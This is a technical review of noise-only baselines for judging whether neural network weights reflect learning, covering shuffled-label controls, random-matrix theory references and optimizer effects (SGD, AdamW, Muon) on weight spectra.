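In the single-author preprint *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) trained all three kinds of run on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten equally common classes. The network had five hidden layers and about 1.5 million weights. It trained on 54,000 images for 100 epochs, using AdamW with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01. Five random seeds gave 15 runs, and the three runs for each seed shared initial weights and batch order.

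With true labels, the networks fitted 99.5% of the training labels and classified 89.4% of the test images correctly. With a fixed shuffle, they memorized the shuffled labels only partially, fitting 67.9% of them, and classified 10.3% of the test images correctly. With a fresh shuffle, both figures were 10.0%. The next table gives the length of the full weight vector and how far the weights moved during the epoch, averaged over the seeds.

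| Epoch | Weight norm: true | Fixed shuffle | Fresh shuffle | Movement in the epoch: true | Fixed shuffle | Fresh shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 46.0 | 30.6 | 29.6 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 102.8 | 108.2 | 36.6 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 128.7 | 135.9 | 34.2 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 0.08 |

The two kinds of shuffle gave almost the same results in the first epoch, as expected. At epoch 10 the fixed-shuffle networks were still at chance on their own training labels, but their weights were moving by 8.0 per epoch, compared with 9.5 for networks trained on true labels.

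AdamW hides much of the difference between the runs. In the first epoch, the average mini-batch gradient was over 50 times as large with true labels as with shuffled ones (4.30 against 0.08), but the weights moved only twice as far. If Adam received only independent noise of constant size, each weight would move by about η√t in t steps. For 1.5 million weights and the 211 steps of an epoch, this gives a total distance of about 17.8. Only the first epoch on true labels exceeded that, and only slightly. Noise could plausibly produce less movement than this, because batch noise partly cancels within an epoch and inactive units receive no gradient. The amount of movement per epoch therefore does not show that any of these networks was learning.

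By epoch 50, the weights of the fresh-shuffle networks had almost stopped moving. Weight decay alone would have moved them by about 0.077 during that epoch, most of the measured 0.089. Accuracy was exactly 10% for every seed, as it would be if each network gave the same answer for every image. If such a network assigns each class a probability of 10%, the gradient for its ten output biases (constants added to the outputs) has an average length of about 0.058 for a batch of 256. Gogulapati measured 0.058 for the whole network's gradient. The hidden layers had probably become inactive, so almost no gradient reached them.

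Late in training, the fixed-shuffle network is memorizing while the fresh-shuffle network has nearly stopped training, so the difference between them does not isolate memorization. The early epochs of the fresh-shuffle run are a better control because its weights were still moving then.

The weight norms are also not enough to determine which networks ended farther from initialization. Under the fixed shuffle, the norm at the end of the first epoch plus the movement during that epoch was 36.4, so the initial norm was at most 36.4. Final displacement was therefore between 92 and 165 with true labels and between 100 and 172 with a fixed shuffle, and these ranges overlap almost completely.

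Gogulapati also computed singular values for 128 neurons, each with 512 incoming weights, in what appears to be the third hidden layer. The table adds approximate values for random weights. "Scaled" means each neuron's weight vector has length 1. Effective rank here is e^H, which is at most 128.

| At epoch 100 | True labels | Fixed shuffle | Fresh shuffle | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
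| Effective rank | 107.6 | 113.2 | 117.8 | about 124 |
| Effective rank, scaled | 110.8 | 119.1 | 119.0 | about 124 |
| Largest singular value | 9.1 | 8.4 | 3.0 | depends on weight size |
| Largest singular value, scaled | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | about 1.5 |

True labels gave the lowest effective rank, which agrees with a separate experiment by Yunis and colleagues. After scaling, the two shuffles differed by only 0.1, even though one network had memorized two thirds of its labels and the other none. The largest scaled singular value was highest under the fresh shuffle and nearly three times the value for random weights. An outlier singular value can therefore appear in a network that has learned nothing about how images relate to labels.

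Gogulapati's formal tests used persistent homology, which treats the neurons' weight vectors as a cloud of points and measures how prominent its loops are. In the third hidden layer, this measure averaged 4.36 over training with true labels, 2.74 with a fixed shuffle and 2.58 with a fresh one. True labels gave the highest value for all five seeds, but none of the seven planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

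With only five pairs of runs, none of the seven comparisons could have been significant at the 0.05 level. The test reverses the signs of the differences between paired runs in every possible combination and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. Five pairs allow 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Correcting for seven comparisons raises it to 0.4375. At least nine seeds would be needed for any comparison to fall below 0.05 after correction. The null result is therefore not evidence that the runs had the same geometry. The norms and singular values in the tables were not tested.

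Gogulapati also tried to predict the type of labels from the first five epochs of a run. The predictions were correct 60.0% of the time using geometric features, 66.7% using simpler measurements such as norms and singular values, and 60.0% using both. The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one run out of 15.

### Matching runs by steps or by loss

How the runs compare also depends on the epoch. At epoch 10, the weight norm on Fashion-MNIST was larger with true labels than with a fixed shuffle (57.7 against 36.1). By epoch 50, it was smaller with true labels, the same reversal as in the linear model with two weights.

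The result changes again when the networks are compared at roughly similar training loss: the fixed-shuffle networks, which were memorizing their labels, had a weight norm about four times as large as the true-label networks. The true-label networks had an average loss of 0.64 in their first epoch and ended it with a norm of 32. The fixed-shuffle networks still had a loss of 0.97 in epoch 100, when their norm was 136.

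Runs matched by number of steps differ in loss and usually in gradient noise. In epoch 100, the average mini-batch gradient was 3.75 with a fixed shuffle and 0.36 with true labels. If most of each gradient was noise, then under plain SGD noise alone would move the fixed-shuffle weights about ten times as far as the true-label weights. AdamW's rescaling removes most of this effect, and the fixed-shuffle weights moved slightly less than the true-label weights.

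Runs matched by loss differ in length. In the Fashion-MNIST example, one run had taken about 211 steps and the other about 21,100. Independent noise of equal size at each step would move the weights ten times as far in the longer run. Weight decay alone would leave 99.8% of each initial weight after the shorter run and 81% after the longer one. A fresh-shuffle run usually cannot be matched to the others by loss, because its average loss cannot stay below the value for guessing from label frequencies, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes.

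Whether to match runs by steps or by loss depends on the question. A researcher can plot the statistic against each and check whether the difference between runs has the same sign on both plots. If it doesn't, each run needs its own noise-only baseline, computed from its own gradients and number of steps. The researcher can then compare how far each run exceeds its baseline.

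## Random-matrix references for weight and update matrices

A random-matrix reference gives the range of singular values expected from a matrix of the same shape and variance whose entries are independent random numbers. Singular values above that range are candidates for learned structure. The reference needs no training, whereas a shuffled-label control needs at least one extra run. The comparison relies on the assumption that, without learning, the matrix would have independent random entries, which is true of initial weights but often not of updates.

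### The Marchenko–Pastur law and its edge

Take an n × m matrix, with n at least as large as m, whose entries are independent and have mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, its singular values ν follow the Marchenko–Pastur law:

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²mν), with ν± = σ(√n ± √m)

The density is zero outside the range from ν₋ to ν₊. The law also holds for non-Gaussian entries, unless their tails are very heavy. For a square matrix, ν₋ is zero and the density is a quarter circle. For a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the singular values run from σ√m to 3σ√m, so outliers can appear below the range as well as above it.

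In a finite matrix, the largest singular value lies near the upper edge, and the Tracy–Widom distribution describes its small fluctuations. For n = m = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, the edge is 0.0632. The largest singular value averages 0.0630, with a standard deviation of 0.00025, and exceeds the edge in about 17% of such matrices.

A value just above the edge is therefore weak evidence of a signal. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) set the cut-off so that only a chosen fraction of noise matrices exceed it. They choose 10%, which raises the cut-off in the example by about 0.1%. In a model with 200 weight matrices, about 20 would still exceed it by chance.

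### When an added signal becomes visible

Now add a signal θuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and θ is the signal's strength. It produces an outlier singular value only if θ exceeds the detection threshold

σ(nm)^(1/4)

Above this threshold, the largest singular value lies near

√((θ² + σ²n)(θ² + σ²m)) / θ

This is larger than θ because the noise adds to the signal. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and its singular vectors are unrelated to u and v. In the example the threshold is 0.032, half the edge.

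| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine between its singular vector and the signal's | Signal's share of the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.063 (the edge) | 0 | 0.09% |
| 0.04 | 0.065 | 0.38 | 0.16% |
| 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.60 | 0.25% |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.90 | 1.0% |

If this matrix is an accumulated update, the noise alone moves the layer a distance of 1 from its initialization, and the signal of 0.05 raises that to 1.00125. Even with σ known exactly, the signal would be hard to detect from this distance, because the squared length of the noise varies by 0.14% between random matrices and the signal adds only 0.25%. It is much easier to detect from the largest singular value, which lies about 28 standard deviations above its average for noise.

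A test for outliers can also miss a larger total signal. Ten signals of strength 0.03 in perpendicular directions together account for 0.9% of the squared norm, but none of them produces an outlier. For the signal of strength 0.05, the squared cosine between the outlier's singular vector and the signal's direction is only 0.60, so the singular vector is a noisy copy of that direction.

These formulas hold exactly only for infinitely large matrices, but the errors are small at practical sizes. Nishikawa and colleagues added a signal with two nonzero singular values to 100 random matrices of 100 × 200 entries. The squared cosine for the larger singular value averaged 0.940, against a predicted 0.939.

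### Shuffling a matrix's own entries

The Marchenko–Pastur law needs a value for σ and assumes that the entries have mean zero and no extreme tails. An analyst can avoid these requirements by randomly permuting all the entries of the measured matrix, computing the singular values of the result, and repeating this many times to build an empirical reference. Each shuffled copy has the same entries as the original, and so the same mean, variance and tails. It is the matrix version of what Theiler and Prichard call a constrained surrogate.

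The Marchenko–Pastur law and the shuffled reference can give different results. Suppose a single entry in the example is 0.07, which is 70 standard deviations. That entry alone is a signal of strength 0.07 and produces a singular value of about 0.084. This is an outlier under the Marchenko–Pastur law but not under the shuffled reference, because the entry has the same effect wherever shuffling puts it. The same happens if all the entries share a small positive mean, which shuffling preserves. A mean of 0.00005, a twentieth of σ, is a signal of strength 0.05. If training had shifted every weight by that amount, comparison with the shuffled reference would not show the shift.

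Shuffling can also create false outliers. Suppose half the rows never change because their units are inactive, and the other half contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014. The squared norm is the same as before, so the shuffled copies still have an edge at 0.063. But the original matrix's singular values extend to 0.076, and about 60 of them lie above the shuffled edge. Shuffling within each row removes this error because it preserves the rows' different variances. If the columns' variances differ too, one can leave every entry in place and randomize only its sign.

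### Spacings and singular vectors

A second group of tests examines the fine structure of the spectrum. The analyst first "unfolds" the singular values, which means rescaling them so that the average gap between neighbours is 1 everywhere. In a random matrix, the gaps s then closely follow the Wigner surmise:

P(s) = (πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4)

Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix are rarely close together, as if they repelled each other. Only 0.8% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 9.5% for points placed independently. The number variance measures this regularity over longer ranges. It is the variance of the number of unfolded values in an interval of a given length. For an interval that holds ten values on average, it is about 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for independent points.

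The reference for singular vectors is the Porter–Thomas distribution. The m entries of a singular vector of a random matrix are approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. A singular vector that depends mainly on a few inputs or units has a few large entries, so its entries don't fit this distribution.

The spacing test needs no estimate of σ because the Wigner surmise holds for many kinds of random matrix. For the same reason, the matrix with the inactive rows would also pass on its nonzero singular values. Outliers barely affect the result, since 20 of them among 512 singular values supply only about 4% of the gaps. Passing the test therefore shows that a matrix has a generic random component, but not how much learned structure it contains.

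*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) gives a more basic reason for caution. If a network learns to imitate a randomly weighted network perfectly, its weights match every random-matrix prediction even though they contain everything it has learned.

### Spectra of trained image classifiers

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compared the weight matrices of many image classifiers with the Marchenko–Pastur law. When a small fully connected network was trained on CIFAR-10, the random bulk of the second layer's spectrum stayed about as wide as it was at initialization, but several outliers appeared. The largest singular value rose from about 1.8 to 2.7, while the norm of the matrix hardly changed.

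Nearly all the large networks Martin and Mahoney examined, including AlexNet and Inception, had weight spectra with long tails and no clear edge between bulk and outliers. They arrange spectra in a sequence of "5+1 phases": random-like, bleeding-out, bulk plus spikes, bulk-decay, heavy-tailed and, as the extra, pathological phase, rank collapse. When they cut the batch size of a small version of AlexNet from 500 to 2, its layers moved from random-like to heavy-tailed and its test accuracy rose. Smaller batches also make every step noisier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heavy tails came from better learning or from noise.

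They describe the tails by a power law, in which the density of the squared singular values λ falls as λ^(−α), and model the spectrum as that of a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries. If the density of the entries falls as x^(−1−μ) with μ below 4, the spectrum has no upper edge even in an infinitely large matrix, so outliers can't be defined as values above the edge. Shuffling the entries directly tests whether such a tail comes from a few very large weights, in which case it survives, or from correlations between weights, in which case it disappears.

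Thamm and colleagues dispute the power laws. In six of the eight layers they tested, drawn from four networks, they either rejected a power law or found that one with an exponential cut-off fitted better. The exceptions were a convolutional layer of a small AlexNet and the last fully connected layer of the full one. They agree that the tails are heavy, but consider the fitted exponent only a rough description of a spectrum. This matters for SETOL, the "semi-empirical theory of learning" that Martin and Christopher Hinrichs published in 2025 as a successor to the earlier work. SETOL uses statistical mechanics to derive the exponent α as a measure of how well a layer has learned. Where no single power law fits, α depends on which part of the tail the analyst chooses.

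Thamm and colleagues describe trained weight matrices as a random bulk with a few informative outliers. Their main example, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, reached about 55% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. After training, most of the second hidden layer's singular values still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve, though the curve had an extra fitted parameter. The spacing test did not reject randomness in any of 22 layers from eight trained networks, which included the large ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. In most layers, only the singular vectors with the largest singular values deviated clearly from the Porter–Thomas distribution.

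Outliers inflate the variance of the whole matrix, so the number counted in a layer depends on how the analyst estimates σ. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two methods that fit σ to the bulk rather than the whole matrix. Bulk eigenvalue matching (BEMA) uses the middle 60% of the singular values, and Gaussian broadening fits the law to a smoothed histogram. The table shows how many singular values exceeded each cut-off in networks trained with SGD.

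| Layer | Singular values | MNIST: BEMA | MNIST: broadening | CIFAR-10: BEMA | CIFAR-10: broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer of a fully connected network | 512 | 20 | 17 | 95 | 112 |
| First fully connected layer of LeNet | 500 | 53 | 53 | 138 | 117 |
| Third convolutional layer of AlexNet | 576 | 42 | 39 | 85 | 89 |
| First fully connected layer of AlexNet | 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

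In these layers, the two counts differ by at most 3 on MNIST but by up to 21 on CIFAR-10, where the law also fits the bulk less well. Some of the 95 to 112 outliers in the first row may therefore come from a poor model of the bulk rather than from distinct learned signals.

To judge the cut-offs, Nishikawa and colleagues estimated the squared cosine between each outlier's singular vector and that of the underlying signal, then averaged these into a score that gave larger outliers more weight. Most scores were between 0.87 and 0.98, and the two methods differed little. The score rose and fell with the network's accuracy as they kept more or fewer singular values. But they computed it by assuming that W is a signal plus independent noise, so a high score cannot confirm that assumption.

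### Transformers

In transformers, how well a weight matrix fits the Marchenko–Pastur law depends on its role. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined the pretrained language models BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B. Each transformer block has query, key and value matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens, and an attention-output matrix, which processes the result. In all three models, the query matrices had more and larger outliers than the attention-output matrices. In block 10 of Pythia, all the singular values of the attention-output matrix fell within the Marchenko–Pastur range.

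Several rectangular matrices also had outliers below the lower edge, including BERT's up-projection, which expands 768 activations to a larger number. To see whether the outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's singular vectors with the principal directions of its layer's input activations. In BERT's up-projection, the best match for an outlier at either end had a cosine above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected for a random vector in 768 dimensions. Singular vectors between the edges had much lower overlap.

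Staats and colleagues used Pythia's published training checkpoints to follow the overlap over time. It was absent at initialization, but after 1,000 updates the largest singular vectors of every matrix type in block 10 overlapped with the activations. The attention-output matrix later lost most of this overlap, while the singular vectors with the smallest singular values in the down-projection gained it only late in training. In block 15, the largest singular vectors of the attention-output matrix did overlap with the activations, which is an exception to their conclusion that these matrices learn little.

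Staats and colleagues estimated σ from the variance of the whole matrix, including its outliers, which makes the estimate too high. If the outliers in a 3,072 × 768 matrix hold 20% of the squared norm, the estimated σ is 12% too high, which raises both edges. Some real outliers then fall below the upper edge, and about 3% of a purely random bulk, or 25 singular values, falls below the lower one. The high overlap is therefore better evidence that the small outliers are related to the data than their position below the lower edge is.

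### Testing the weights or the accumulated update

In a trained weight matrix W, most of the bulk of the spectrum usually comes from the random initial weights. A good fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore mainly shows that the initial weights are still present in W, and provides little evidence about gradient noise.

The initial weights also make the test less sensitive. A 1,000 × 1,000 layer is commonly initialized with a standard deviation of 0.032, which puts the edge at 2.0 and the detection threshold at 1.0. The signal of strength 0.05 from the earlier example would be detectable in the accumulated update ΔW, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, but it would need to be 20 times as strong to be detectable in W.

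Thamm and colleagues trained a network whose weights barely changed. They multiplied its outputs by five before converting them to probabilities and scaled down the loss to compensate, so that small changes in the weights had large effects. The network reached 50.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, versus 55.2% with normal training. Its second-layer weights passed every random-matrix test, including the test of singular vectors.

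The result changed when Thamm and colleagues subtracted the initial weights to get the update matrix ΔW. The spacings and number variance of ΔW still matched a random matrix, but its singular values did not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the largest ones had non-random singular vectors. They infer that the network stores what it has learned in these vectors. That inference holds only if noise alone would not produce the same pattern in ΔW.

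### Why gradient noise need not follow the law

For a single training example, the gradient of a fully connected layer is an outer product δxᵀ, where x contains the layer's input activations and δ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. This matrix has only one nonzero singular value. If each example contributes one activation vector, the gradient of a batch of 32 has at most 32 nonzero singular values, whereas a random 512 × 512 matrix has 512.

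Adding up many of these products fills in the remaining directions, but slowly. If all the activations and errors are independent Gaussian noise, then in a 1,000 × 1,000 layer the edge of the sum after 1,000 examples is 30% higher than the Marchenko–Pastur edge for the same variance, and after 10,000 it is still 4.5% higher. With σ = 0.001, the edge after 1,000 examples is 0.082, well above the 0.070 at which the example signal appears.

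Another departure from the law remains however many examples the network processes, because real activations are correlated. If errors and activations are independent of each other, the noise part of ΔW approaches

Σ_δ^(1/2) · Z · Σ_x^(1/2)

Here Z has independent Gaussian entries with equal variance, and Σ_δ and Σ_x are the averages of δδᵀ and xxᵀ. The noise is strongest along the directions in which the activations are largest.

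This effect can be large in networks with ReLU units. Their outputs are never negative, so all activation vectors share a common component. For 1,000 ReLU units with independent standard Gaussian inputs, this component accounts for 32% of the average squared length. If the errors are random with mean zero, a single singular value then accounts for 32% of the squared norm of ΔW. For an update of norm 1, that singular value is about 0.57, nine times the Marchenko–Pastur edge, even though the network has learned nothing. Shuffling all the entries of ΔW destroys the shared component, so the singular value is also an outlier relative to the shuffled reference. The same mechanism may have contributed to the outlier that Gogulapati found in networks trained on freshly shuffled labels.

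It also weakens the evidence from overlap with the activations. In the formula above, the leading right singular vectors of pure noise align with the principal directions of the activations, the same alignment that Staats and colleagues found for large outliers. If weight decay has removed most of the initial weights, noise could also explain some of the overlap at the smallest singular values, because directions with little activation receive small updates. Alignment with the activations therefore shows that a matrix reflects the structure of its inputs, which can happen without the network learning the task.

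A fairer reference for ΔW is the noise-only baseline built from the network's own gradients, with singular values in place of principal components. It keeps the limited number of examples and the correlations between activations. Adaptive optimizers change the spectrum further and sometimes produce heavy tails by themselves.

### Noise that makes singular values repel

The references so far describe a matrix at one moment. Dyson Brownian motion describes how the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix move when its entries receive random kicks. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, apply it to SGD. They assume that each weight receives independent Gaussian noise and follow the eigenvalues xᵢ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. For learning rate η and batch size B, one step is

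xᵢ ← xᵢ + ηKᵢ + (η²/B)·Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢ²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (η/√B)·√2·gᵢξᵢ

The first added term is directed motion, where the average gradient sets Kᵢ. The middle term pushes neighbouring eigenvalues apart, more strongly the closer they are. The last term is noise, with strength gᵢ and a fresh standard Gaussian number ξᵢ.

A 2 × 2 symmetric matrix shows where this repulsion comes from. If its diagonal entries are a and b and its off-diagonal entry is c, its eigenvalues differ by √((a − b)² + 4c²). This gap closes only if a = b and c = 0 both hold, which almost never happens under random perturbations.

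If the average gradient pulls each eigenvalue towards a preferred value, the eigenvalues settle into a stationary distribution. Let Vᵢ be the potential whose downhill slope is Kᵢ. The distribution is then proportional to

∏ᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| · exp(−(B/η)·Σᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ)/gᵢ²)

The learning rate η and batch size B enter only through their ratio, η/B. Near a minimum, the variance of each eigenvalue is proportional to η/B. Two eigenvalues that would be equal at the minimum are separated by an average gap proportional to √(η/B), so quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate halves the gap.

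Aarts and colleagues tested this on restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learn the probability distribution of their data. Each machine had ten visible and ten hidden units, and its target had ten eigenvalues, eight of which formed four equal pairs. They trained 7,500 machines at each setting, with learning rates η from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 4 to 64. The learned eigenvalues in each pair were never exactly equal. The gaps between them followed the Wigner surmise, and the average gap grew in proportion to √(η/B).

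In the second test, a linear "student" matrix learned to copy a 2 × 2 "teacher". Ordinary batch noise vanishes as the student approaches the teacher, so Aarts and colleagues added artificial noise. The average gap showed the predicted square-root growth, with a fitted coefficient of 1.87 against a theoretical 1.77. Because they built the noise to match the theory, this test checks the mathematics but does not show that real gradient noise has this form.

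The ratio η/B also sets the spread of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process around a minimum, so it is not specific to matrices either. The distribution of the gaps is the more distinctive prediction. *Random Matrix Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Park, Favoni and colleagues, 2024) extends the tests to a linear network with one hidden layer.

For a transformer, the evidence is less direct. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024), Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues trained a small GPT with about 210,000 weights using AdamW and examined its 64 × 16 key matrices. Because these have so few singular values, they repeated the training at least 50 times to get reliable statistics. The spacings matched the Wigner surmise at initialization, after 1,000 steps and after 5,000. Since the random initial weights already have these spacings, the later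 agreement doesn't show that gradient noise moved the eigenvalues as the theory describes. They did not test the dependence on η/B, because AdamW adapts its step sizes.

The spectrum changed more. By the end of training, 15–25% of it had moved into a tail above the Marchenko–Pastur curve. The variance parameter of the fitted curve rose from 1/3 to nearly 1 in some layers, which Aarts and colleagues suggest may come from further randomization. If every step added independent noise of variance s² to each weight, random initial weights with variance σ₀² would have variance σ₀² + s²t after t steps, and their spectrum would widen but keep its Marchenko–Pastur shape. But learning could also enlarge many weights at once, and the experiment had no noise-only run for comparison.

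*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives equations for the singular values themselves, assuming equal noise in all directions. With no average gradient, the squared singular values again repel each other. (The printed equation appears to contain an error in its constants. For a single weight it gives an average growth of 3ηD, where D is the noise strength, but the square of a random walk with that noise grows at 2ηD.)

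A version for one singular value, with an added pull towards zero, has a stationary gamma distribution. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) credits this work with the first theoretical explanation of why trained networks have a bulk and a tail. However, the tail of a gamma distribution falls exponentially, so it cannot produce the power laws that Martin and Mahoney fitted. The single-value version also omits the repulsion between singular values.

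Outer-product gradients violate the assumption of equal, independent noise. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) relaxes this assumption for multilayer networks by giving each pair of eigenvalues its own repulsion strength, calculated from the variance of the gradient. These strengths change with the weights, which makes the equations hard to solve, so the paper works with the average spacing instead.

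## What the optimizer does to the spectrum by itself

Most of the noise formulas so far describe SGD, whose steps are proportional to the gradient. Adam and the newer optimizer Muon change the size and shape of each gradient before applying it, so each has its own noise-only baseline. A displacement or spectrum that would suggest learning under one optimizer can come from noise alone under another.

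### Noise-only displacement under Adam and AdamW

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose g is pure noise with standard deviation s, independent from step to step. If β₂ is close to 1, √v stays near s. A single gradient's contributions to m add up to g over the following steps, so it eventually moves the weight by ηg/s. After t steps, the weight's displacement has a standard deviation of

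η√t

The noise level s cancels out, so a weight whose gradients are around 0.000001 wanders as far as one whose gradients are around 0.01. With η = 0.001, each weight wanders about 0.1 in 10,000 steps. The weights in a layer with 128 inputs typically start with a standard deviation of 1/√128 ≈ 0.088, so noise alone can move them by more than their initial size.

Successive steps are correlated, as they are under SGD with momentum, so the length of a single step (about 0.23η for β₁ = 0.9) is a poor guide to this distance.

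Adam also changes the earlier batch-size test. Quadrupling the batch size now leaves the displacement from noise unchanged instead of halving it. It doubles the displacement from a weak, steady gradient, because Adam divides that gradient by the noise level, which is half as large.

With AdamW's weight decay at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the initial weights shrink to 37% of their size after 1,000 steps. Each step adds η² to a weight's variance, and decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of the accumulated variance, so the noise settles at a standard deviation of √(η/(2λ)), or 0.022. The table gives the expected result for a 128 × 128 matrix with an initial norm of 11.3.

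| Steps | Distance from initialization, no decay | Distance from initialization, λ = 1 | Norm of the weights, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 2.9 |

With decay, the distance rises quickly and levels off just above the initial norm. The weights keep moving on this plateau, and two checkpoints taken thousands of steps apart would differ by about 4, even though the distance curve looks much like that of a network that had found a solution and stayed there. In layers followed by normalization, where only the direction of the weights matters, the same balance of decay and noise keeps that direction turning steadily.

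Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, derive a similar limit from a continuous-time model of AdamW. As gradient noise grows, diffusion rises only to a ceiling set by η, and falls towards zero if ε is much larger than the noise. They also model the squared weight norm as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In their experiments, networks settled at a smaller norm under stronger weight decay. They trained on the full batch, so mini-batch noise could not have caused the fluctuations in their runs, and the experiments don't directly test the noise-only walk.

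### Singular values of sign-like and orthogonalized steps

On its first step, Adam has seen only one gradient, so it moves every weight up or down by the learning rate η. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, the update has norm 1,000η whatever the gradient's size, and its singular values depend only on the pattern of signs. If the signs are independent, the spectrum looks random and the largest singular value is about 63η. If the gradient is an outer product δxᵀ, its signs also form an outer product, and the update has a single nonzero singular value of 1,000η.

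Over many steps of pure noise, Adam removes false outliers caused by differences in input scale, but not those caused by correlations between inputs. Suppose 10 of a layer's 1,000 inputs have activations ten times as large as the rest. Under SGD, the noise in those ten columns is also ten times as large and produces ten singular values about five times the edge of the rest. Adam divides each column by its own noise level, so these outliers disappear. In the earlier example of 1,000 ReLU units, the activations are correlated but all have the same scale. Dividing by the noise level doesn't remove the correlations, so Adam leaves that outlier almost unchanged.

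Muon rescales the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then applies an approximation of UVᵀ. This orthogonalization keeps the singular vectors and makes all the nonzero singular values equal. The resulting spectrum is flatter than that of noise. A 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix has a stable rank of about 250 and an effective rank of about 800, whereas an exactly orthogonalized matrix reaches the maximum of 1,000 on both measures. A full-rank Muon step is therefore no evidence that the gradient was random.

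The spectrum doesn't stay flat as noisy steps accumulate. The sum of t independent random orthogonal matrices has a largest singular value of about 2√(t − 1), so after ten steps its stable rank has fallen to about 278, close to the value for a random matrix. In practice, the stable rank falls more slowly because successive Muon steps share momentum.

Muon also prevents the outlier that correlated activations can cause. If a square momentum matrix has full rank, the step changes the layer's response to every input direction by the same magnitude. Independent noise steps then spread equally over all input directions on average, however unequal the activations are. An outlier in the accumulated update is therefore better evidence of directed motion under Muon than under SGD or Adam.

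### Comparisons on the same task

Measurements agree with this account of Muon's steps. *Musec* (2026) tracked the updates to NanoGPT-Medium, a GPT-2-style language model, and found that Muon's updates had nearly the maximum effective rank in both the attention and feed-forward matrices.

The spectra of the trained weights also differ between optimizers. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) averaged results over ten random seeds and found more even singular values under Muon than under Adam from the start of training. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher stable and effective ranks under Muon in most layers of three networks that classify 3D objects.

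Two results make it less likely that a faster optimizer produces a different spectrum simply because the model has learned more. *Muon$^p$* (2026) changes only the power to which Muon raises the singular values of its updates, and the effective rank of the trained weights fell much more sharply than under ordinary Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares optimizers at equal loss in a simple classification model. It proves that Muon gives a higher effective rank than Adam at every loss below that of uniform guessing, and a higher one than gradient descent over part of that range.

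The optimizer's effect on the spectrum also depends on the data. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon when a small language model was trained on Shakespeare. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it collapsed under neither, and AdamW performed better. AdamW therefore does not always produce low rank, and high rank does not guarantee a better model.

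*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) separates the effects of the update's large and small singular values. Normalizing the largest ones kept the weight spectrum stable, but runs that normalized only those led AdamW early and then fell behind even normalized SGD. Orthogonalizing everything except the few largest nearly matched full Muon. A flat weight spectrum and fast learning therefore come partly from different parts of the update.

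*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on the same task with SGD and Adam. SGD left one outlier in the weight spectrum, whereas Adam produced a heavy tail. The heavy tail also appeared when training began with a few large Adam steps and finished with small SGD steps.

### Heavy tails without gradient noise

Earlier explanations of heavy-tailed spectra relied on noise. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) showed that noise whose effect scales with the weights can give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution, but left the proof for singular values to future work. *From SGD to Spectra* likewise attributes the bulk and tail of trained spectra to the randomness of SGD.

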